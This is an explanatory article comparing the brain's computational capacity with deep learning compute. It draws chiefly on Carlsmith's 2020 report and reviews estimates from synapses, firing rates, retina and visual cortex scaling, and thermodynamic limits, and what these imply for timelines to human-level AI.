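# The brain's computation compared with deep learning, and what it implies for the timing of human-level AI

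## What is being compared, and in what units

The human brain is the only known system that can do all the cognitive work people do. For decades, scientists and futurists have used it to guess how powerful a computer must be to do the same work, and when such a computer might exist. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's flow of information as early as 1958. Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of when computer hardware would match the brain.

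Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, also makes the comparison appealing because its basic unit loosely imitates a brain cell and its results depend on how much computation is used. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models improve smoothly as computation increases. If human-level AI (AI that can do the cognitive work people can do) needs roughly as much computation as the brain, we might be able to use the brain to estimate roughly when to expect such AI.

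Estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10^13 operations per second (a 1 followed by 13 zeros) to more than 10^21, so the highest are roughly 100 million times the lowest.

### Biological and artificial neurons

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. It has a cell body, branches called dendrites that mostly bring signals in, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals out. The far end of the axon splits and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses.

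Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which creates a voltage across it. A signal that arrives at a synapse slightly raises or lowers this voltage. The changes from many synapses combine along the dendrites. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse also called an action potential. The spike travels down the axon. At each synapse it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the next cell, which changes that cell's voltage.

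Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the next neuron, and neuroscientists often summarise that strength as one number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes. This account comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith regards the basics as settled but lists much that they leave out, including chemicals that spread through whole groups of neurons, direct electrical links between cells, and the non-neuronal cells called glia. How much any of these contribute to what the brain can do is an open question.

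An artificial neuron is much simpler. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −3 and a constant of zero, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the total falls to −1 and the neuron outputs zero. The function has to be non-linear because a stack of purely linear layers could be replaced by a single linear layer. A deep network has many layers of these neurons, and training adjusts their weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters.

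The usual analogy pairs an artificial weight with the strength of a synapse, and an artificial neuron's output with a real neuron's firing rate. The analogy is rough because a real neuron sends all-or-nothing pulses at particular moments, and its dendrites may do much more than sum their inputs.

### The brain in numbers

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. That figure comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that with so small a sample the average could lie anywhere between about 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, suggests between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimating when human-level AI will arrive, because the highest and lowest figures differ by less than a factor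 of two.

Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15.

Several early estimates of the brain's computation assumed that neurons fire around 100 times a second on average. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but the average is almost certainly much lower. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie of how many spikes the brain's energy supply could support. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

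Recordings long suggested higher firing rates because, as the review *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains, experimenters used to push an electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell that was firing vigorously, and so tended to miss quiet ones. Another review, *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, gives 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second as typical of recordings in living human cortex, though some studies report 4 to 7. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

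The brain runs on about 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts.

### Counting computation

The usual unit of computation in this debate is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the rate. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, so readers have to check which one a given number means.

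A quoted rate may also be either a chip's advertised peak or what it achieves in use. The Nvidia GH200, a chip for AI work, has a nominal peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that a Swiss project's GH200s each sustained 270 to 300 trillion FLOP/s while training a small language model, partly because a limit on electrical power kept them from ever reaching their peak.

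FLOP/s measure only how fast a computer does arithmetic. A computer also needs enough memory, and it must move data to its arithmetic units fast enough that they don't sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate, and warns that his estimates therefore don't show which actual machines could match a person.

Running compute is the computation a finished system uses while it performs a task, and training compute is the total used to produce the system. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

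For language models there are two handy rules of thumb, both of which appear in the work of Kaplan and colleagues. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition. So running a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. As *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-writing model, sets out, this pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because it has to trace the effect of the weights and of the inputs as well. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for D tokens of training text:

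training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For example, the first generation of the Swiss model Apertus includes a version with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Running it takes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so writing ten tokens a second takes 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Training it took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team's detailed count is 7% higher, at 6.74 × 10^24. A single chip sustaining 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s would need more than 650 years to do this training. The project used up to 4,096 chips, which could finish in about two months at that speed.

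The rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters in these models. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, adds more computation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to play chess and found that the best share of the budget for this stage rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Despite these limits, the European Commission accepts the 6ND formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which allow companies an error of 30% either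 way.

### From the brain to a date

Getting from a brain to a calendar year takes four steps:

1. Estimate the rate at which the brain computes, in FLOP/s.
2. Infer the rate a machine needs in order to perform as well.
3. Infer the training compute it would take to produce that machine.
4. Find the year in which somebody can afford that much training.

Estimates of the brain's computing rate depend on which biological events count as computation. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the published estimates at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and attributes the spread to this choice. Counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding dendritic computation and then slower chemical signals raises the estimate.

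Even if we knew the brain's rate of computation exactly, a machine might need a lower rate to match it, because the brain evolved to fit in a skull and run on little energy, and could never be redesigned from scratch. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, Carlsmith (2020) gives these constraints as reasons why brain-based figures might be too high. A machine might also need a higher rate if its software is inefficient.

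The compute needed to run a system also does not determine the compute needed to train it. In two of the European Commission's worked examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, while one with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs about a sixth as much compute to run but took nearly twice as much to train. To estimate training compute from running compute, a forecaster has to know how much experience a human-level system would need, and that cannot be derived from the brain's FLOP/s.

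Finally, converting a training budget into a date requires assumptions about chip prices, how much people will spend, and how quickly better algorithms will make training cheaper. Someone must also know how to use the hardware. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but it did not think like a person. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized this problem and gave separate arguments that the software would be developed.

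Errors in different steps can also cancel out. A forecast could predict the right year even if its brain estimate were a thousand times too low and its training estimate a thousand times too pessimistic. A correct date would therefore be weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

### What a brain estimate does and does not claim

Carlsmith compares the problem to working out whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, with only one old bridge to look at. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but it may be far more than necessary, since nobody has shown that the old bridge was efficient.

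An amount of computation that is *enough* for human-level performance sets only an upper limit on the amount *required*. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Evidence from the brain can support a claim about what is enough much more easily than one about what is required, because a single working example can show that an amount is enough but not that less would fail.

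People also confuse matching what the brain does with simulating how it does it. Carlsmith's target is performance, which means turning the right inputs into the right outputs by any internal process. An example is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. Simulation aims to reproduce the biology, and the computation this requires depends on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which Carlsmith reviews, range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than doing the sum.

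This is also why discussions of the computation "equivalent" to a brain tend to be unproductive. If the old bridge is made of steel, we can't say how many bricks it is equivalent to until we know what the bricks are for.

### Three views of what follows

One view is that existing hardware can roughly match the brain's computation, since an estimate for the brain such as 10^15 FLOP/s is about the nominal peak of a single modern AI chip. On this view, brain-based estimates of training compute can give at least rough dates for human-level AI.

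A second view is that these figures are too low because each neuron does far more than an artificial neuron's weighted sum. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015, and people who reason this way doubt that machines will match the brain this century.

The third view is that we cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive even from an accurate count of the brain's operations, because the timing depends on when algorithms, data and engineering become good enough.

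## Estimates from counting synapses and spikes

The view that machines can already match the brain's computation rests mainly on an estimate that multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the spike's effect. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it starts from the brain's physical mechanisms. Most published estimates of the brain's computation use some version of it.

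### The calculation

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith's firing rate is 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, where one event is one spike arriving at one synapse. Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event:

brain FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per event

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
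| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

The middle column takes the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate depends most on the number of FLOP allowed per event. Raising that number from 1 to 100 multiplies the estimate by a hundred, while the synapse count and the firing rate can each change it only tenfold. It also has the least evidence behind it, because neuroscientists can count synapses and record spikes but have no instrument to measure how many FLOP each event is equivalent to.

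### What happens at a synapse

The case for 1 FLOP is that a spike's arrival only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which a computer can reproduce with a single addition. An artificial neuron also has to multiply each input by a weight, but a spike is either present or absent, so no multiplication is needed. The addition can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32-bit numbers. Estimates of how much information a synapse's strength holds range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

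Real synapses are more complicated than this because channels in the receiving cell take time to open and close, so the effect of a spike builds up and fades. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to reproduce this process over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith gets the top of the range, 100 FLOP, by adding a margin to this one published figure for anything else that might matter. Two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarise these details with little compute or leave them out.

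Synapses are also unreliable. When a spike arrives, the chance that a given release site releases neurotransmitter can be below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith expects that imitating this randomness would take little compute. The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him that it is still an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

The count assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving, and this assumption matters more than anything in the table. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With an interval of one millisecond, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of synaptic events. Carlsmith sees no need to count updates between spikes, because a synapse whose strength isn't changing has no effect until a spike arrives. But today's AI systems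 often multiply by zero anyway, so a machine built from ordinary chips might not avoid all the extra computation.

### The decision to fire

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires, given its inputs. This may take roughly as much computation as modeling the synapses. There are at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, but the model only has to process the average synapse once a second or less, while it may need to update each neuron a thousand times a second to check whether the voltage has crossed the threshold.

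The cost then depends on how detailed the model is. Carlsmith works through several, each applied to 10^11 neurons:

- A simple threshold function like those in artificial networks, computed every 10 milliseconds at 1 FLOP a time, comes to 10^13 FLOP/s.
- A two-equation model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which imitates many of the firing patterns of real neurons, costs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.
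- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for how different ion channels open and close, costs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith treats the Hodgkin-Huxley figure as a high estimate and suspects most computational neuroscientists with a view would consider that much detail unnecessary. Anthony Zador, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thinks something even simpler than Izhikevich's model is adequate. The computation required could also be lower if a computer doesn't have to check every neuron at every step. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a short period and calculating all its output spikes for that period at once.

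None of these three models represents the dendrites separately, and a model that does can cost far more.

### Learning

The estimates so far are for synapses with fixed strengths. Brains also learn new tasks, so an estimate for everything the brain can do has to include the computation needed to change those strengths.

Some of the changes are so rare that they would add little computation, even if each one required a large calculation. Adult humans seem to grow at most a few hundred new neurons a day. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit) disappear over two weeks, and a similar share form. By comparison, 10^14 synaptic events occur every second. Other changes are much faster. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second, and one kind of learning depends on the order of spikes only a few milliseconds apart.

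Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, so Carlsmith looks at how much compute known rules need. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Carlsmith estimates that gradient descent, the method behind deep learning, takes roughly twice as much compute as running the network alone. The usual rule of thumb for language models, 6 FLOP per parameter in training and 2 in use, implies three times as much. A more elaborate theory by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, which may help with learning new things without overwriting old ones. That might take 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one number per synapse, though Carlsmith is very unsure of this figure.

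The brain's energy use also suggests a limit on how much computation learning requires. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, learning can't require more computation than signalling does. That assumption may well be wrong, because a process that uses hardly any energy in a cell can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

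Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, which keeps the total within his earlier range. Strictly, adding synapses, firing and learning would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he ignores the factor of three because the inputs are so rough.

Carlsmith also calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. Because channels far outnumber synapses, a compute budget per synapse could then be much too small. Carlsmith replies that our ignorance about learning doesn't by itself make a high estimate likely.

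### The signals left out

The brain also sends signals by means other than spikes crossing synapses, and some of these clearly affect behaviour. Carlsmith thinks they would add little to an estimate that already reaches 10^17 FLOP/s, mainly because he has the impression that computational neuroscientists generally treat spikes and changes in synapses as the brain's main way of processing information. His findings about the other signals seem to him compatible with that view, since they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes crossing synapses, or less clearly relevant to what the brain can do.

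Neuropeptides, for example, are large signalling molecules that drift through the space between cells and affect whole groups of them. Most act through receptors whose effects start slowly and can last for minutes. In one well-studied part of the brain's hormone system, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides. A model could represent a slow signal to thousands of cells with a few numbers, updated occasionally.

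Glia are about as common as neurons, not ten times as common as textbooks long claimed. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including glia would only about double the estimate for neurons alone. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia did most of the computing. But in zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes keep track of evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then trigger a change in behaviour. A single human astrocyte may also contact around two million synapses, far more than a typical neuron has, so counting cells may understate what astrocytes could do.

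Carlsmith's case is weakest for the direct electrical junctions between neurons. They are faster than chemical synapses and connect specific cells, so he can't set them aside as slow or untargeted. They also pass current continuously, so a model might have to update them at every time step. If those steps last a millisecond and each chemical synapse receives one spike a second, electrical junctions would need to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to avoid dominating the computation. Carlsmith says they are probably much rarer, but he has no count and relies mainly on neuroscientists treating them as a side issue.

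Several of the experts had doubts about this line of reasoning. Eve Marder, who studies the small circuits that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, pointed out that fast and slow processes interact, and that neuroscientists separate them partly because of the limits of their experiments and computers. Adam Marblestone found it hard to rule out that slow processes are numerous enough to add up to a lot of computation. Carlsmith admits that his interviewees weren't a representative sample of the field and probably leaned towards lower estimates.

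### How often neurons fire

Older counts often assumed much higher firing rates. In a blog post, Westbury (2014) used 200 spikes per second, reasoning that a neuron can fire about once every 5 milliseconds. Kurzweil used the same interval in a 2005 calculation. But this is a neuron's recovery time, which sets its maximum firing rate, not its average. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used recovery times in its review *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) to calculate a similar ceiling of 250 to 1,000 spikes per second. Its best guess for the average is 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

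Estimates of firing rates from recordings still disagree with estimates from the brain's energy use. Recordings from the visual areas of cats and macaques shown videos averaged about 4 spikes per second in the cats and 18 in the macaques. But these included only cells that responded to what the animal saw, and around 90% of neurons may be too quiet for such experiments to detect. AI Impacts therefore divides the recorded rates by ten, to get between 0.3 and 1.8 spikes per second. This correction is rough, since the share of quiet cells varies a lot between brain regions and some types of neuron are always active.

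The estimate from energy use starts with Lennie's figure of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex. AI Impacts extends this to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume and firing rate. The cortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so on this assumption the rest of the brain must have a higher firing rate, and the average for the whole brain is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44 = 0.29 spikes per second. AI Impacts has little confidence in the exact number. Carlsmith gives the energy evidence the most weight, but the experts he spoke to tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes per second.

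If neurons fired 10 times per second on average, the top of Carlsmith's range for synapses would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s. But a brain with the highest synapse count might not have enough energy to sustain that rate, because each spike uses more energy in a brain with more synapses.

A rate near 1 per second would greatly reduce the older estimates. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second. Nick Bostrom's 1998 count used a rate of 100, and Kurzweil's 1999 count used 200 for each connection. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, also made an estimate that allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for the important non-linear effects in neurons and their connections: 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 100 signals per second × 10^3 calculations = 10^19. The table changes only the rate. Each writer counts "operations" or "calculations",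 which may not equal FLOP.

| Count | Rate assumed (per second) | Original result | Result at 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 100 | about 10^17 | about 10^15 |
| Merkle | 10 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, with non-linear effects | 100 | 10^19 | 10^17 |

All four corrected figures fall within Carlsmith's range. But the counts share a method, and if it is wrong they are all wrong, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence for the range.

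Kurzweil's best-known figure, 10^16 calculations per second, doesn't belong in the table because he derived it from what it would take to simulate the functions of all the brain's regions. Correcting the firing rate therefore doesn't change it. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037, a 100,000-fold fall in price over 14 years. At that pace, a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation would move these dates by only about six years. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he uses 10^14.

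Recent papers still rely on figures of this kind. In May 2026 Sharma adopted 10^16 FLOP/s as a central value for the brain, citing reviews that treat synaptic events as floating-point operations, and used it to express the world's AI computing in brains. Sharma estimates that data centres had between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s available for AI in 2024, or roughly 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 would give ten times as many. Sharma offers the unit as a rough yardstick and warns that it doesn't count minds. The paper adds no new evidence about the brain, since it takes its value from earlier work.

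### Why spikes might be enough

The best argument for counting spikes is that neurons influence distant neurons mainly through spikes. A cell's internal chemistry can be extremely complex, but it affects what a person says or does only if it changes the signals the cell passes on. A model that responds to incoming signals with the right outgoing ones could therefore replace the cell, even if it left out nearly everything inside. Carlsmith first heard this argument from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic.

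The argument helps us decide what a model can leave out, but not how much computation the rest takes. Even a small input and a small output can require a huge calculation. RSA-240, a number used as a code-breaking challenge, is only about 800 bits long, but finding its two prime factors took many machines the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. Some of the experts thought a neuron's job must be fairly simple because so little information goes in and out. By Carlsmith's rough figures, a neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send about 10. Neurons don't seem to be doing anything like factoring RSA-240, and Carlsmith suspects the experts' argument is a good one, but he couldn't turn it into a number.

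Artificial networks offer some indirect support for these estimates. They perform difficult tasks with very simple units, and they often work about as well when engineers swap one non-linear function for another. Perhaps exactly how a biological neuron responds doesn't matter much either. But real neurons may do something more powerful that engineers haven't copied, and some experiments on imitating single neurons suggest that much more computation is needed.

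Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start from simple models that have worked and want a reason to add detail, while others start from the complexity of the biology and want a reason to leave any of it out. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a roundworm, thinks people should plan around the most demanding estimates because so much is unknown.

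The count could also be far too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent something that a computer could store as one number. In one analysis that Carlsmith cites, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions.

He also tries the method on a machine whose computing power we know. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Assuming 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10^14. The estimate is too high by a factor of about 200,000. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked couldn't correct it by counting transistors more carefully.

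## Estimates from function, energy and communication

Counting a machine's parts can mislead when nobody knows which parts matter, as with the transistors in the V100. Carlsmith therefore tries three other approaches. The first is to find a program that does the same job as part of the brain and scale up its computation to the whole brain. The second is to use the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation, and the third is to compare how much information moves within brains and computers.

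### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most neural tissue, and robots that can see have to do some of the same work.

This gave Hans Moravec a rough exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer power. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, made the calculation in four steps:

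1. Each optic nerve fibre reports on one patch of the image and signals a difference in light across space or time. A million fibres therefore make a million detections of edges or motion per image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, or 10 million detections.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
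4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

For an estimate this rough, Carlsmith treats an instruction as equal to a FLOP, though the two aren't quite the same. Moravec's result is then a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure.

Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The estimate instead assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

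The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version that scaled by number of neurons instead of by size, which gave 10^13. He came to prefer size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently for that, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith finds that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ, with Moravec putting it at 0.02 grams and Rahul Sarpeshkar at 0.4. Depending on how the scaling is done, Moravec's figure for the retina implies anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

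Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to different light levels, anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points. A program that did all of this would need more than 10^9 instructions per second, but nobody has worked out how many more.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells fire, and Carlsmith looks at two of them. One, from 2019, predicts salamander cells' responses to natural images almost as well as the cells' own variability allows. The other, from 2017, models primate cells and captures about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that they would take about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole human retina, or 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20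 FLOP/s.

These higher estimates depend heavily on how many cells the computation is divided among. Most of the salamander network's computation happens in its first layer, which many cells can share. The network needs around 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if it serves about ten cells, as in a typical experiment, but only about 10^7 if it serves 2,500. Carlsmith uses the lower figure but isn't sure how many cells to assume.

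The networks may also be much larger than necessary. Nobody had tried hard to find the smallest one that works, and predicting individual spikes may be harder than extracting the information that the rest of the brain uses. Image classifiers process much larger images with a similar amount of computation, and they identify objects as well as detecting edges. Carlsmith therefore treats the retina networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

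Even a perfect estimate for the retina might not carry over to the brain. The retina probably changes less with experience, has fewer connections and less feedback, and has to be thin and transparent enough for light to pass through. Not all of these differences imply that the rest of the brain does more computing for its size. Moravec argued that vision matters so much for survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the retina isn't especially simple compared with other circuits and probably has about a hundred cell types.

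### Scaling up from the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, resembles the rest of the brain more than the retina does. Carlsmith compares it with neural networks that label photographs. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. It chooses from 1,000 categories, and its top five guesses include the right label about 95% of the time, roughly what a person scored on the same kind of test. People can recognise about ten images a second, and a network working at that speed would need about 10^10 FLOP/s.

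There is some reason to think the visual cortex and image-recognition networks do related work. Both contain units that respond to edges, curves and colours. In a 2019 study of monkeys, a network trained only to label images accounted for about half of the explainable variation in how cells in V1, the first area of the visual cortex, responded to pictures, more than earlier models had.

To get from the network to the brain, Carlsmith has to guess how much of the brain does the network's job, and how much more computation the network would need to do that job as well as people do. He calls his guesses "very made-up". The shares below go by number of neurons:

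| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain doing this job | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.003–0.03% |
| FLOP/s for human-level labelling | 10^11 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13–10^14 | 10^15–10^16 | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

The share of the visual cortex's work that an image classifier does is hard even to define, because the visual cortex doesn't only label images. In mice, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. In the 2019 monkey study, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the V1 cells. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from his colleague Nick Beckstead, who likens the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no sensible answer, so even a bound as low as "at least a millionth" may not help.

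It is also unclear what human-level labelling would require. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, image classifiers still made mistakes that people don't. Their accuracy fell by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the biases of earlier tests. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, as well as individual objects such as a particular mug. The amount of computation depends heavily on the task. A network that finds and outlines several objects in a picture used about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2.

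Carlsmith nevertheless takes the comparison between V1 and EfficientNet-B2 as weak evidence that his range from counting synapses isn't much too low. To get an estimate for the brain well above 10^17 FLOP/s, one has to assume that matching just 1% of V1 takes about a thousand times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 uses.

Estimates based on other tasks are lower. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared a speech recognition system with at least 0.1% of the brain and got 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also compared a translation system with 1% of the brain and got 10^13. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated 10^14 calculations per second from software that locates sounds. All three estimates depend on a guess about how much of the brain does the task, and Carlsmith didn't check the estimates.

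### A ceiling from the energy supply

Physics puts a minimum price on one part of computing, which is erasing information. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to a known value, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the computer's entropy. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall, so the computer has to give off heat to its surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

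energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and skull, which are at about 310 kelvins (37°C), so each erased bit costs at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

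The true maximum must be lower, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes on upkeep, such as making proteins.

Converting a limit on bit erasures into a limit on FLOP/s requires further assumptions. If the brain did ordinary computer arithmetic, each operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one would erase at least 8 bits, so the brain could perform at most about 9 × 10^20 of these operations per second. The most efficient digital circuits in one 2011 comparison erase 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

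Carlsmith's ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a machine that matches the brain depends on two assumptions. The first is that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, or uses as much energy as erasing one. The second is that a computer can reproduce such an operation with one FLOP. These assumptions may not hold for the brain.

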